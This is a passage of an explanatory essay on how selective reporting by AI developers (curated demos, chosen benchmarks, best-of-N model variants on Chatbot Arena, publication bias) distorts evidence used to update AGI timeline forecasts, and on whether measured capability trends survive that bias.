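# Selection effects in the evidence used to update AGI forecasts

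## How evidence about AI progress reaches forecasters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters who estimate when it will arrive learn about AI progress mostly from results that someone chose to publish, such as demonstrations, newly solved problems, studies, and scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models). These results are rarely a fair sample of everything that developers and researchers tried. The resulting distortion is a selection effect, and the process that determines which results reach forecasters, deliberately or not, is a filter. Depending on the filter, an impressive result can be strong evidence that AGI is near or almost no evidence.

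### What a forecast is and where it starts

An AGI forecast gives the probability that some milestone will arrive by some date. Forecasters need to specify the milestone because people often mean different things by "timelines", as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson's milestone was computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks several milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Another is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is the group's definition of AGI.

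Before looking at any AI system, a forecaster can set a starting probability, called an outside-view prior, from base rates and the history of other technologies. Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built one by imagining a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that AGI does not yet exist. Each year without AGI counts as a failed trial. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success on the next trial, after *n* failures and no successes, is 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 failed years, AGI would have a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the following year and about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

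Davidson thought this was too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of trying. He preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which he judged reasonable for an ambitious goal that a serious scientific field is pursuing. That lowers the probability by 2036 to 4%. Counting trials in researcher-years or computing power raises it again, since he expected both to grow quickly. His central estimate was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and he acknowledged that the inputs are highly subjective.

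Someone in isolation since 1956 would have no evidence of what AI systems can do. Davidson noted in 2021 that the wide gaps in existing systems' abilities should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years. In the five years since, such evidence has mostly moved forecasts earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder (the date by which he gives it even odds) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited new time-horizon measurements from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as well as the impressiveness of one new Anthropic model, Anthropic's revenue, and the predictions of researchers at AI companies. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually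 50%.

Most of the evidence that reaches forecasters depends in some way on the companies whose progress they are forecasting. These companies decide which models to release and when, and their own staff make the predictions.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should a piece of evidence move a forecast? The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same thing as odds of 1 to 9. In the version that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out for students, the rule is a single multiplication:

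posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near. A developer announces that it will give its model one attempt at a hard task and publish the result either way. The attempt has a 20% chance of success if AGI is near and a 2% chance if it is far. If the model succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 20/2 = 10, so the forecaster's odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9 and the probability rises from 10% to about 53%.

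If the model had failed, the ratio would have been 80/98, or about 0.82, and the probability would have fallen only from 10% to about 8%. This asymmetry doesn't bias the forecast if the forecaster hears about both outcomes, because the frequent small decreases after failures offset the rare large increases after successes on average. But if failures go unannounced and the forecaster doesn't treat silence as evidence, the forecast rises after each success without the offsetting decreases.

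A likelihood ratio of 10 is strong evidence by the standards of this field. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Moving from Davidson's 8% to even odds requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 11.5, and rather more given that his 8% covered nine further years. One clean success of the kind just described would provide most of that evidence, so it matters a good deal whether a published success carries a ratio of 10.

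### Evidence that someone chose to show

The example worked because the developer had committed to making one attempt and publishing the outcome, but few published results come with such a commitment. The forecaster usually learns that a developer showed a success, and has to calculate the likelihood ratio for that fact. If the developer made many attempts and disclosed only the successful one, it was more likely to have a success to show whether AGI is near or far, and the ratio is smaller. A developer who could always find some success to show would show one with probability 100% in either case. The ratio would then be 1, and the forecaster who started at 10% should stay at 10%.

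*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the classic treatment of selectively reported evidence. Its main example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

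The arithmetic supports his claim. The same true report leads to different probabilities depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker chose those three flips beforehand and would have reported them however they landed, each head doubles the odds and the probability rises to 89%. If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability falls to 6%. If the speaker picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the report is nearly as likely from one coin as from the other, and the probability is about 59%.

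The Monty Hall problem illustrates the same point. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host opens door 3, reveals a goat, and offers a switch to door 2. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis compare how probable the host's action is under each hypothesis. In the usual version, the host knows where the car is and must open a losing door that the contestant did not pick. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the other doors and opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he must open door 3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 in favour of door 2, and the contestant should switch. If the host instead chooses at random between doors 2 and 3, and so could reveal the car, the chance that he opens door 3 and shows a goat is one half under either hypothesis, and switching gains nothing. Yudkowsky adds a host who opens a door only when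 the contestant has already picked the winner, so that switching always loses.

In all three games, the contestant sees an open door with a goat behind it. Fallis and Lewis complain that many well-known explanations of the puzzle reach the right answer by reasoning that ignores the host's rule, so they fail when the rule changes. A forecaster who asks only whether a published result is genuine makes much the same mistake.

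Evidence from an interested party can still be informative, though Yudkowsky came close to dismissing it entirely in an earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*. He contrasted a curious inquirer, who examines two boxes for signs of a diamond and then writes down a conclusion, with a clever arguer, who takes money from the owner of one box and writes down the conclusion first. He wrote that the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replied that a convincing case is still some evidence, because it is usually harder to make for a false claim than for a true one. This seems right, and it applies to AI. Every developer can find some result to show, but some could not produce a proof of a famous open problem however many attempts they made. The later essay also warns against using filtering as an excuse to dismiss evidence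 one dislikes.

Weak evidence can also be informative when someone has chosen to present it. One commenter on the later essay observed that when an arguer opens with weak points, the listener learns that the arguer chose to lead with them. This inference holds only if the arguer is trying to impress, which is not always clear for AI releases. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered its estimated probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, mainly because progress that year had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps, even from big training runs such as GPT-5's. A reader asked whether OpenAI had meant GPT-5 to be its most impressive model, or had wanted to match its competitors with a model as small and cheap to run as possible. If OpenAI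 had wanted the latter, GPT-5 was weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looked.

The source of a claim matters for the same reason. The November 2026 forecast relied most on one METR report about Anthropic, and Mowshowitz asked why anyone had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. The companies' statements were already evidence, but weaker evidence than an outside evaluator's report, because a company that gains from looking fast might well describe its progress as fast whether or not it was, and an outside evaluator has less reason to. The AI Futures Project used similar reasoning in April, when it gave company researchers' predictions a little weight. If nobody at the companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the predictions of those who did expect it had to count slightly in its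 favour.

### The filters

Under Yudkowsky's essay the economist Robin Hanson asked what filters are typical of particular areas of life, and therefore what testimony in each is worth. For AI progress the main ones are these:

- Curated demonstrations: a developer shows the runs that went well.
- Choice of benchmark: a developer reports the tests on which its model does best, out of the many it could have reported.
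- Choice of model variant: a developer tries several versions or settings of a model and publishes the highest score.
- Unreported failures: nobody announces the problems a model attempted and did not solve, a gap that the mathematician Terence Tao has remarked on in his own field.
- Publication bias: researchers write up, and journals accept, striking findings more readily than null ones.
- Withheld results: a developer keeps its strongest models or most telling data to itself for commercial, safety or security reasons.
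- News and social media: editors and users pass on what is surprising or alarming, so the forecaster hears about the extremes.

Most of these selection effects make AI look more capable than it is, but withholding usually makes it look less capable. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI said that it had an experimental model able to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and did not plan to release anything that strong for many months, according to a comment on Redwood Research's blog that quotes the announcement. Anyone judging the state of the art by GPT-5 alone would have underestimated it. An organization can also publish a conclusion but withhold the evidence for it. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this, as 凤凰网's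 *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) noted.

People who agree on Bayes' rule still disagree about how to update on the published record, because some filters make it overstate progress and others make it understate progress. Some hold that the record overstates progress, since successes are published and failures mostly are not, and that forecasters should therefore update less than the headlines suggest. Others accept that individual results make models look better than they are, but argue that the rate of improvement is still roughly accurate if the filter has stayed much the same from year to year, since it would then inflate early and late results alike. Still others think the record understates progress, because the leading companies keep their best systems and findings internal for months, so outsiders always see an earlier state of the technology.

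## The view that published results overstate progress

Some sceptics think forecasters should barely change their forecasts when a developer announces a new result. Developers control almost every step between a model and its headline score. They choose the tests, the model version and the runs that the public sees, and they don't have to disclose the rest. A company could therefore publish a steady series of impressive results whether AGI is two years away or thirty, in which case each result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

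*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to forecasts of early AGI. The writer calls benchmarks "a very bad source of evidence" because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being informative once people aim at it. Developers can raise a score by training on similar tasks, even without contamination (training on the test questions themselves), and the higher score is then weak evidence of ability at other kinds of work.

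The writer mainly criticizes arguments told as stories, and forecasting models that are not widely accepted among researchers. The main example of both is *AI 2027*, a story about the near future that the AI Futures Project published with supporting forecasting models. The writer compares such models to budgets for a railway project, where supporters and opponents on a city council each pick the passenger numbers that give the answer they want.

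The post also objects to the way *AI 2027* and other forecasts use METR's time-horizon measurements. These cover a narrow range of tasks, many unlike real programming work. Software can check code automatically, and the writer thinks this explains why progress in coding has been so fast. If so, extending that trend to all intellectual work would be an evidence mismatch, the post's term for using evidence for one thing as evidence for another.

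Commenters asked what would count as evidence by this standard. One pointed out that benchmarks come from machine-learning research, that nobody invented them to support short timelines, and that animal studies are also imperfect stand-ins for human disease. The writer replied that "evidence" in the post meant rigorous studies that other studies corroborate, and that a replication of METR's work with better methods would be welcome. That standard is too strict for a forecast, though it may be reasonable for spending public money. An unreplicated study of a narrow set of tasks can still have a likelihood ratio above 1, and a forecaster should then update a little. The size of the update depends on how much freedom developers have and how much they gain from using it.

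### Choosing the benchmark

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) presented *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They read the press release or company blog post announcing each of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and recorded every benchmark it mentioned. Seven of the developers were Western, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and four were Chinese. Of the releases, 112 came with at least one benchmark result, and together they mentioned 231 different benchmarks.

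Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each highlighted by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, and it appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone comparing two new models from their announcements may therefore find very few shared scores.

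Developers also described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "Reasoning", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Benchmark authors increasingly work in the industry that builds the models being tested. Across the whole dataset, 43.9% of benchmark authors had industry affiliations and 39.0% had academic ones. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%, and among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, industry's share was 64.5%. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they then reported their own models' results, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A company is more likely to have favorable results to report when it builds a benchmark around a skill it is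 working on, even though doing so isn't cheating.

The popular tests also lean heavily towards mathematics. Baack and colleagues put its share among the 15 most popular benchmarks at 41.7%, but this is a share of subject labels, and a benchmark could have several. Mathematics accounted for 10 of the 24 labels, so 10 of the 15 benchmarks carried it. The labelling is rather loose, since one of those ten is GPQA Diamond, whose questions are all in chemistry, physics and biology according to the same paper's breakdown. The tests still lean towards mathematics, which matters for AGI forecasts because answers in mathematics, like those in coding, are easy to check, unlike the results of most professional work.

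Nearly three-quarters of announcements (74.5%) highlighted at least one of the top five tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Two of these, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, are explicitly intended to track progress towards "Expert AGI", meaning a system that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In practice, the five tests concentrate on science and technical subjects, and their designers do not define the difference between knowledge and reasoning.

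Known errors did little to discourage developers from mentioning a test. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another test in the group, had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that test came after the report.

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". They think companies probably run more benchmarks than they announce, which is surely right. But they could not see the omitted results, so they could not check whether those were worse than the published ones. Selective reporting also doesn't explain all of the fragmentation in benchmarks, because the dataset includes models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and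 these need different tests.

The study also covered only a single year, so its data cannot show whether developers have become more selective. It left out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases and could contain some of the missing scores. One author assigned the subject labels, though the other two reviewed them. The study is good evidence that developers have a lot of freedom to choose which scores they report, but it contains no estimate of how many points this adds to published results.

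### Choosing the model variant

A developer can also hold the test fixed and choose among models. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see two anonymous models' answers, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of head-to-head votes.

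Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site under anonymous labels, without having to publish the scores. In a sample of contests collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Google had 10, Amazon had 7, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

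This is a best-of-*N* strategy, which means reporting only the highest of *N* results. It raises the published score in two ways. Each score is partly luck because it rests on a limited number of votes, and the highest of many scores will usually belong to a variant that was lucky. The variants may also differ in how much voters like them, in which case the winner is partly lucky and partly better at pleasing voters.

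Singh and colleagues give two estimates, both from simulation, of how much this adds. In their summary of findings, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the body of the paper, testing 20 variants raises it by about 50. These can't both be right for the same set-up, since more variants should give a larger gain.

They also ran a live test on the site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, the company where several of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticises, and the authors disclosed this.

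The site's operators disputed much of the paper. In their reply, Arena said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine such models in 2025, counting image models. It estimated the boost from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to winning fewer than 52% of votes against an otherwise equal model. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the plot behind the 100-point claim had not simulated votes. The plot drew scores from a bell curve, so the size of the gain depended on how wide a curve the authors had chosen. The body of the paper describes a simulation that does generate votes, which gives a gain of 50 points.

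Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is true, since identical models' scores can differ only by chance, but a developer can exploit that chance by entering two copies and reporting the higher score. Arena's better argument is that the resulting advantage shrinks after a model's release, because the site keeps collecting votes and the selection does not affect the new ones.

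New votes do not remove the other part of the gain. The operators regard that part as harmless, since helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark. This is fair if the model voters rank highest is also the most capable. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that voters tend to prefer bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A variant that wins by formatting its answers this way will keep winning however many new votes come in, so an AGI forecaster should worry more about this preference than about luck.

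Unequal access to the site's data creates a related problem. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) received under 30% between them. In one experiment, they trained a model first on a mixture with no Chatbot Arena data and then on one with 70%. Its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site's operators replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain might not carry over to the live site.

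Nobody outside Meta knows what its 27 variants scored, so the better evidence comes from what happened after Llama 4's release. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. Anyone who updated a forecast on that score was relying on a model that Meta had not released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. The standard version ranked 32nd on 12 April 2025, according to The Decoder, which cautioned that the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal. The Decoder also reported on a *Financial Times* interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different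 benchmarks.

The operators have since changed some of their rules. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in after release. They had originally planned to do this only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, they keep a public list of retired models. A developer that wants an early listing must also confirm in writing that the model on the site is the same as the one it will release.

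LMArena did not adopt the paper's first recommendation, to publish every private score. Developers may still test several variants and only they see the results, so readers don't know how many attempts preceded a reported success. The number is probably large for some models, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* mentions more than 300 pre-release tests alongside just over 400 public models. Willison had asked for a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and the scores of those it didn't release.

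### Edited and curated demonstrations

Unlike a benchmark, a demonstration has no scoring rule, so the developer decides what counts as success as well as what to show.

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new Gemini model appeared to hold a live spoken conversation about objects that a person was drawing and moving around in front of it. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* appeared. Google's staff had actually given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. The video's description disclosed that they had shortened the response times, and a blog post that Google published at the same time explained the method, but someone who only watched the video would have seen neither disclosure.

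The video also left out failures. One scene shows the model tracking an object hidden under one of several cups. According to Google's blog post, quoted in Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*, the model did not always get this right, and swapping two empty cups sometimes caused errors. Google did not say how often. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference a few days later, saying "The video is completely real" and that all the prompts and responses were real too (Fortune, 2023). That may well be so, but genuine responses to still pictures and typed hints are much weaker evidence of real-time perception than what the video appears to show.

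A more recent case involves long-running AI agents, which work through a task over many steps without someone directing each one. In January 2026 the coding company Cursor announced that hundreds of agents, working together for close to a week, had written a web browser from scratch in more than a million lines of code. Lin's announcement, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, presented this as a test of how far agents can go on projects that take human teams months. Cursor's chief executive wrote on social media that the browser "kind of works", and his post drew more than 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

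Two days after the announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes tried to build the browser from the published code. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the programmer reported that compiling it produced 34 errors and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor had supplied a video and a link to the code, but no build instructions or known working version. The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" was also somewhat overstated, since nindalf noticed on a discussion forum that the project's dependencies included existing components for reading web pages and style sheets and for running JavaScript.

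Later evidence suggested that the demonstration had some value. Within days, people were looking at pages the browser had displayed. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reprints Willison's description of Google's home page in the browser, which looked mostly correct apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus icon. He had recently predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he now thought he might have been off by three years.

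*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how the critic, embedding-shapes, then built a browser in three days with a single agent. Written in Rust like Cursor's browser, it had about 20,000 lines of code, used no outside Rust libraries, and displayed ordinary web pages. The critic guided the agent, whereas Cursor had advertised a week of unattended work. Still, the result suggests that AI could already do much of what Cursor's flawed demonstration had seemed to show, and with far less code. A forecaster who had dismissed Cursor's browser entirely would have been further from the truth than one who had halved the update to their forecast.

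### Failures missing from research papers

Selection also affects the results in academic papers. Researchers who propose a new method choose what to compare it with, and a weak baseline (an old or badly tuned competitor) makes almost any method look good. Training a model usually involves randomness, so researchers can also repeat a run and report the best result. If the method fails, they may never write the paper. Baack and colleagues cite a warning by Sculley and others that chasing leaderboard positions risks a "winner's curse", in which improving scores hide a lack of scientific understanding.

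McGreivy and Hakim measured some of this overstatement in one field, in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024). Engineers solve these equations to simulate air and water flow, and many researchers have tried to solve them faster with machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim reasoned that a fair comparison needs an efficient conventional method and either equal accuracy or equal running time. Otherwise, a neural network that gives a rough answer quickly can appear to beat a conventional program that is computing a far more precise one. Of 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. The review also found signs that researchers left unfavourable results out of their papers and that papers with negative results went unpublished.

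The study is relevant because these researchers had weaker commercial reasons to exaggerate than an AI company does, and most of them still set up comparisons that favoured their own method. Some of the new methods might have beaten a strong baseline too, so the result doesn't mean that 79% of the claimed advantages were false. The study also didn't examine the large general-purpose models that AGI forecasts mostly depend on.

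### What a biased sample leaves open

The sceptics are right about the direction of the bias, and it is a mistake to take announcements at face value. Each of these choices tends to make a published result look better than a typical one, and the effects can add up when a developer picks the best variant, reports it on the tests where it scores highest and illustrates it with the best run.

Sharply discounting published results requires a further premise, that the bias is large compared with the progress shown, and there is much less evidence for that. For Chatbot Arena, where both sides had data, estimates of the gain from private testing range from 11 points to about 100. The benchmark study contains no unreported scores to compare with the reported ones, and Google never said how often Gemini lost track of the cup. Knowing that someone chose the results could justify a discount of a tenth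 or of nine-tenths, and *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* offers no way to tell which. One commenter there made roughly this point, agreeing that forecasters should shrink uncertain estimates and that many fail to, but arguing that how far to shrink them is a quantitative question that "can come out either way". Answering it requires either the number of attempts or a second measurement that the developer did not choose.

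## The view that the trend survives selection

Forecasters who extrapolate trends accept most of the sceptics' complaints about individual results but still update almost fully on the published record. They mainly argue that a steady bias does not change the measured rate of progress. They also argue that competition may push developers to disclose weak results, and that some successes are informative however many failures came before them.

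### Level and slope

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 7 months, and published results always make it look twice as long as it is. The published curve then lies one doubling above the true curve and rises at the same rate. A forecaster who trusts the published curve will expect each milestone 7 months before it arrives, however far away it is.

Now suppose the inflation starts at zero and grows to one extra doubling over 24 months. With a true doubling time of 7 months, true ability doubles about 3.4 times in that period and published ability about 4.4 times, so the apparent doubling time is about 5.4 months. The resulting forecast error is larger for more distant milestones. If a milestone is actually 60 months away, constant inflation makes it look 53 months away, and growing inflation makes it look about 41 months away.

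The argument therefore holds even if the filter is biased, as long as the bias isn't growing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) applies it to surveys of Anthropic's staff. The surveys asked about coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The forecasters track uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means no speed-up. That quantity grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months, or every 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. They wrote that employees probably overestimate the benefit, but that growth was still very fast unless the overestimate had also been growing significantly.

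A constant bias preserves the trend only if it multiplies the gain over 1x. If employees always report twice the true gain, uplift minus one still doubles at the true rate. If they instead always overstate their total speed by a fifth, the true figures are about 1.04x and 3.33x, and uplift minus one actually grew more than fiftyfold, which is faster than the reports suggest. Kokotajlo settled on 2x for current uplift and five months for the doubling time, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, so he discounted both the level and the growth rate.

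Forecasting from trends can also lengthen timelines, as it did for Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research after GPT-5. His probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to about 15% after the 2025 results. In April 2026, he raised it to slightly under 30% in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. If evidence caused both changes, he was treating the 2025 results as having a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.5 and the later ones a little over 2. These are moderate updates for someone who takes the trend seriously.

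### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show whether progress has sped up. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes how the best models passed 90% on major benchmarks at different times between 2020 and 2025, after which those tests no longer distinguished leading models. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

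For each model, Epoch estimates an ability. For each benchmark, it estimates a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise once ability approaches the difficulty. The three are linked by one equation:

predicted score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one connect the two, so Epoch can fit all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that estimated ability rises in a straight line over time, even though the calculation uses no dates.

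Epoch AI later found a bend in the line. It analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, keeping only the 17 that had the highest score when they came out. The best-fitting line rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The data favoured a bend over a single straight line by a ratio of about 5.7. The size and date of the speed-up are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.3x to 3.1x and March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential, so the evidence for faster progress is better than the evidence for a sudden change. Epoch later put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

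Increasingly selective reporting is an implausible explanation for the speed-up. The extra 7 points a year add up to about 12 points between April 2024 and December 2025, or more than two doublings of the time horizon at the launch rate. Selective reporting would have to inflate scores by that much more at the end of the period than at the start. Epoch AI runs many of the tests itself and takes other scores from independently run leaderboards, and both sources report results whether or not they are favorable to the developer. It took scores for a set of older benchmarks from developers' own reports, so if anything, cherry-picking probably inflated the early part of the curve more than the late part, which would make the speed-up look smaller.

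Contamination isn't new either. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cites an analysis that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples in training. Leaked questions therefore inflated some early scores too, though nobody has shown that the inflation stayed constant.

### Tests chosen with current models in mind

The index is still subject to Goodhart's law even when testing is independent. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which could lead the index to overestimate some models. This inflates the trend only for readers who treat the index as a measure of general ability, as AGI forecasters usually do.

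The best evidence on this comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight possible growth curves on each of four measures. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon, and a combined score from several mathematics tests. On these, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The result held when Epoch changed how it prepared the data, including when it adjusted the data to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

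The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. Epoch warned that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect acceleration reliably. It also noted that the three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, easily checked skills that developers have targeted.

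The choice of benchmarks may add to the effect. People who design a new test want one that current models partly fail and that separates strong models from weak ones. As old tests saturate, the index depends more on newer ones, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* warns that this changing set complicates long-term comparisons. If the newer tests mostly reward multi-step mathematics and coding, the index will overstate the general improvement of a model trained for multi-step reasoning. METR's longer tasks also require getting many steps right, so the same training could bend both curves at about the same time.

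Epoch AI described its result as consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence if the two measures could be wrong for the same reason. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 5.7 in favour of a real acceleration, the combined ratio would be about 32. But if a change in the kind of task tested explains both accelerations, the second measure adds almost no evidence, and the first has a likelihood ratio below 5.7 for an acceleration in general ability.

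The size of any speed-up also depends on the units. Epoch's method assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the index could still rank models, but a 10-point gain might represent a larger improvement in one part of the scale than in another. METR's recent study of Anthropic had a similar problem. According to 凤凰网, the study's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's internal index was rising ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on how METR estimated task difficulty.

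Refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score would help test this objection. If the bend disappeared, the newer benchmarks would be the likely cause. If it remained, the objection would be weaker but not refuted, because developers could also have trained for the older benchmarks, many of which are now too easy to distinguish the best models.

Whether selection has strengthened over time seems to depend on which results a forecaster follows. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are shorter than on METR's tasks by a factor of 2 or 3, and that this gap was not growing rapidly. A gap of that size delays the trend by one or two doublings and supports the argument that selection affects the trend's level rather than its slope, though this was only his impression. But for software tasks that are easy and cheap to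 check and need few new ideas, he put the 50% time horizon at about 20 times the figure for METR's tasks, up from the 4 times he had expected. He also thought that progress on these tasks was speeding up. Developers choose such tasks for demonstrations, so a trend based on demonstrations probably exaggerates the rate of general progress.

The measured slope is good evidence about mathematics and programming, where forecasters can take it almost at face value. It is much weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. The AI Futures Project made a similarly limited claim in its April forecast, calling the time-horizon trend flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation.

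### Competition and disclosure

The level-versus-slope argument doesn't depend on developers being open, but according to an older argument in economics, competition should make them open anyway. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces this argument to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. They showed that someone who can prove any true claim will end up revealing everything if the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. Economists call this unravelling.

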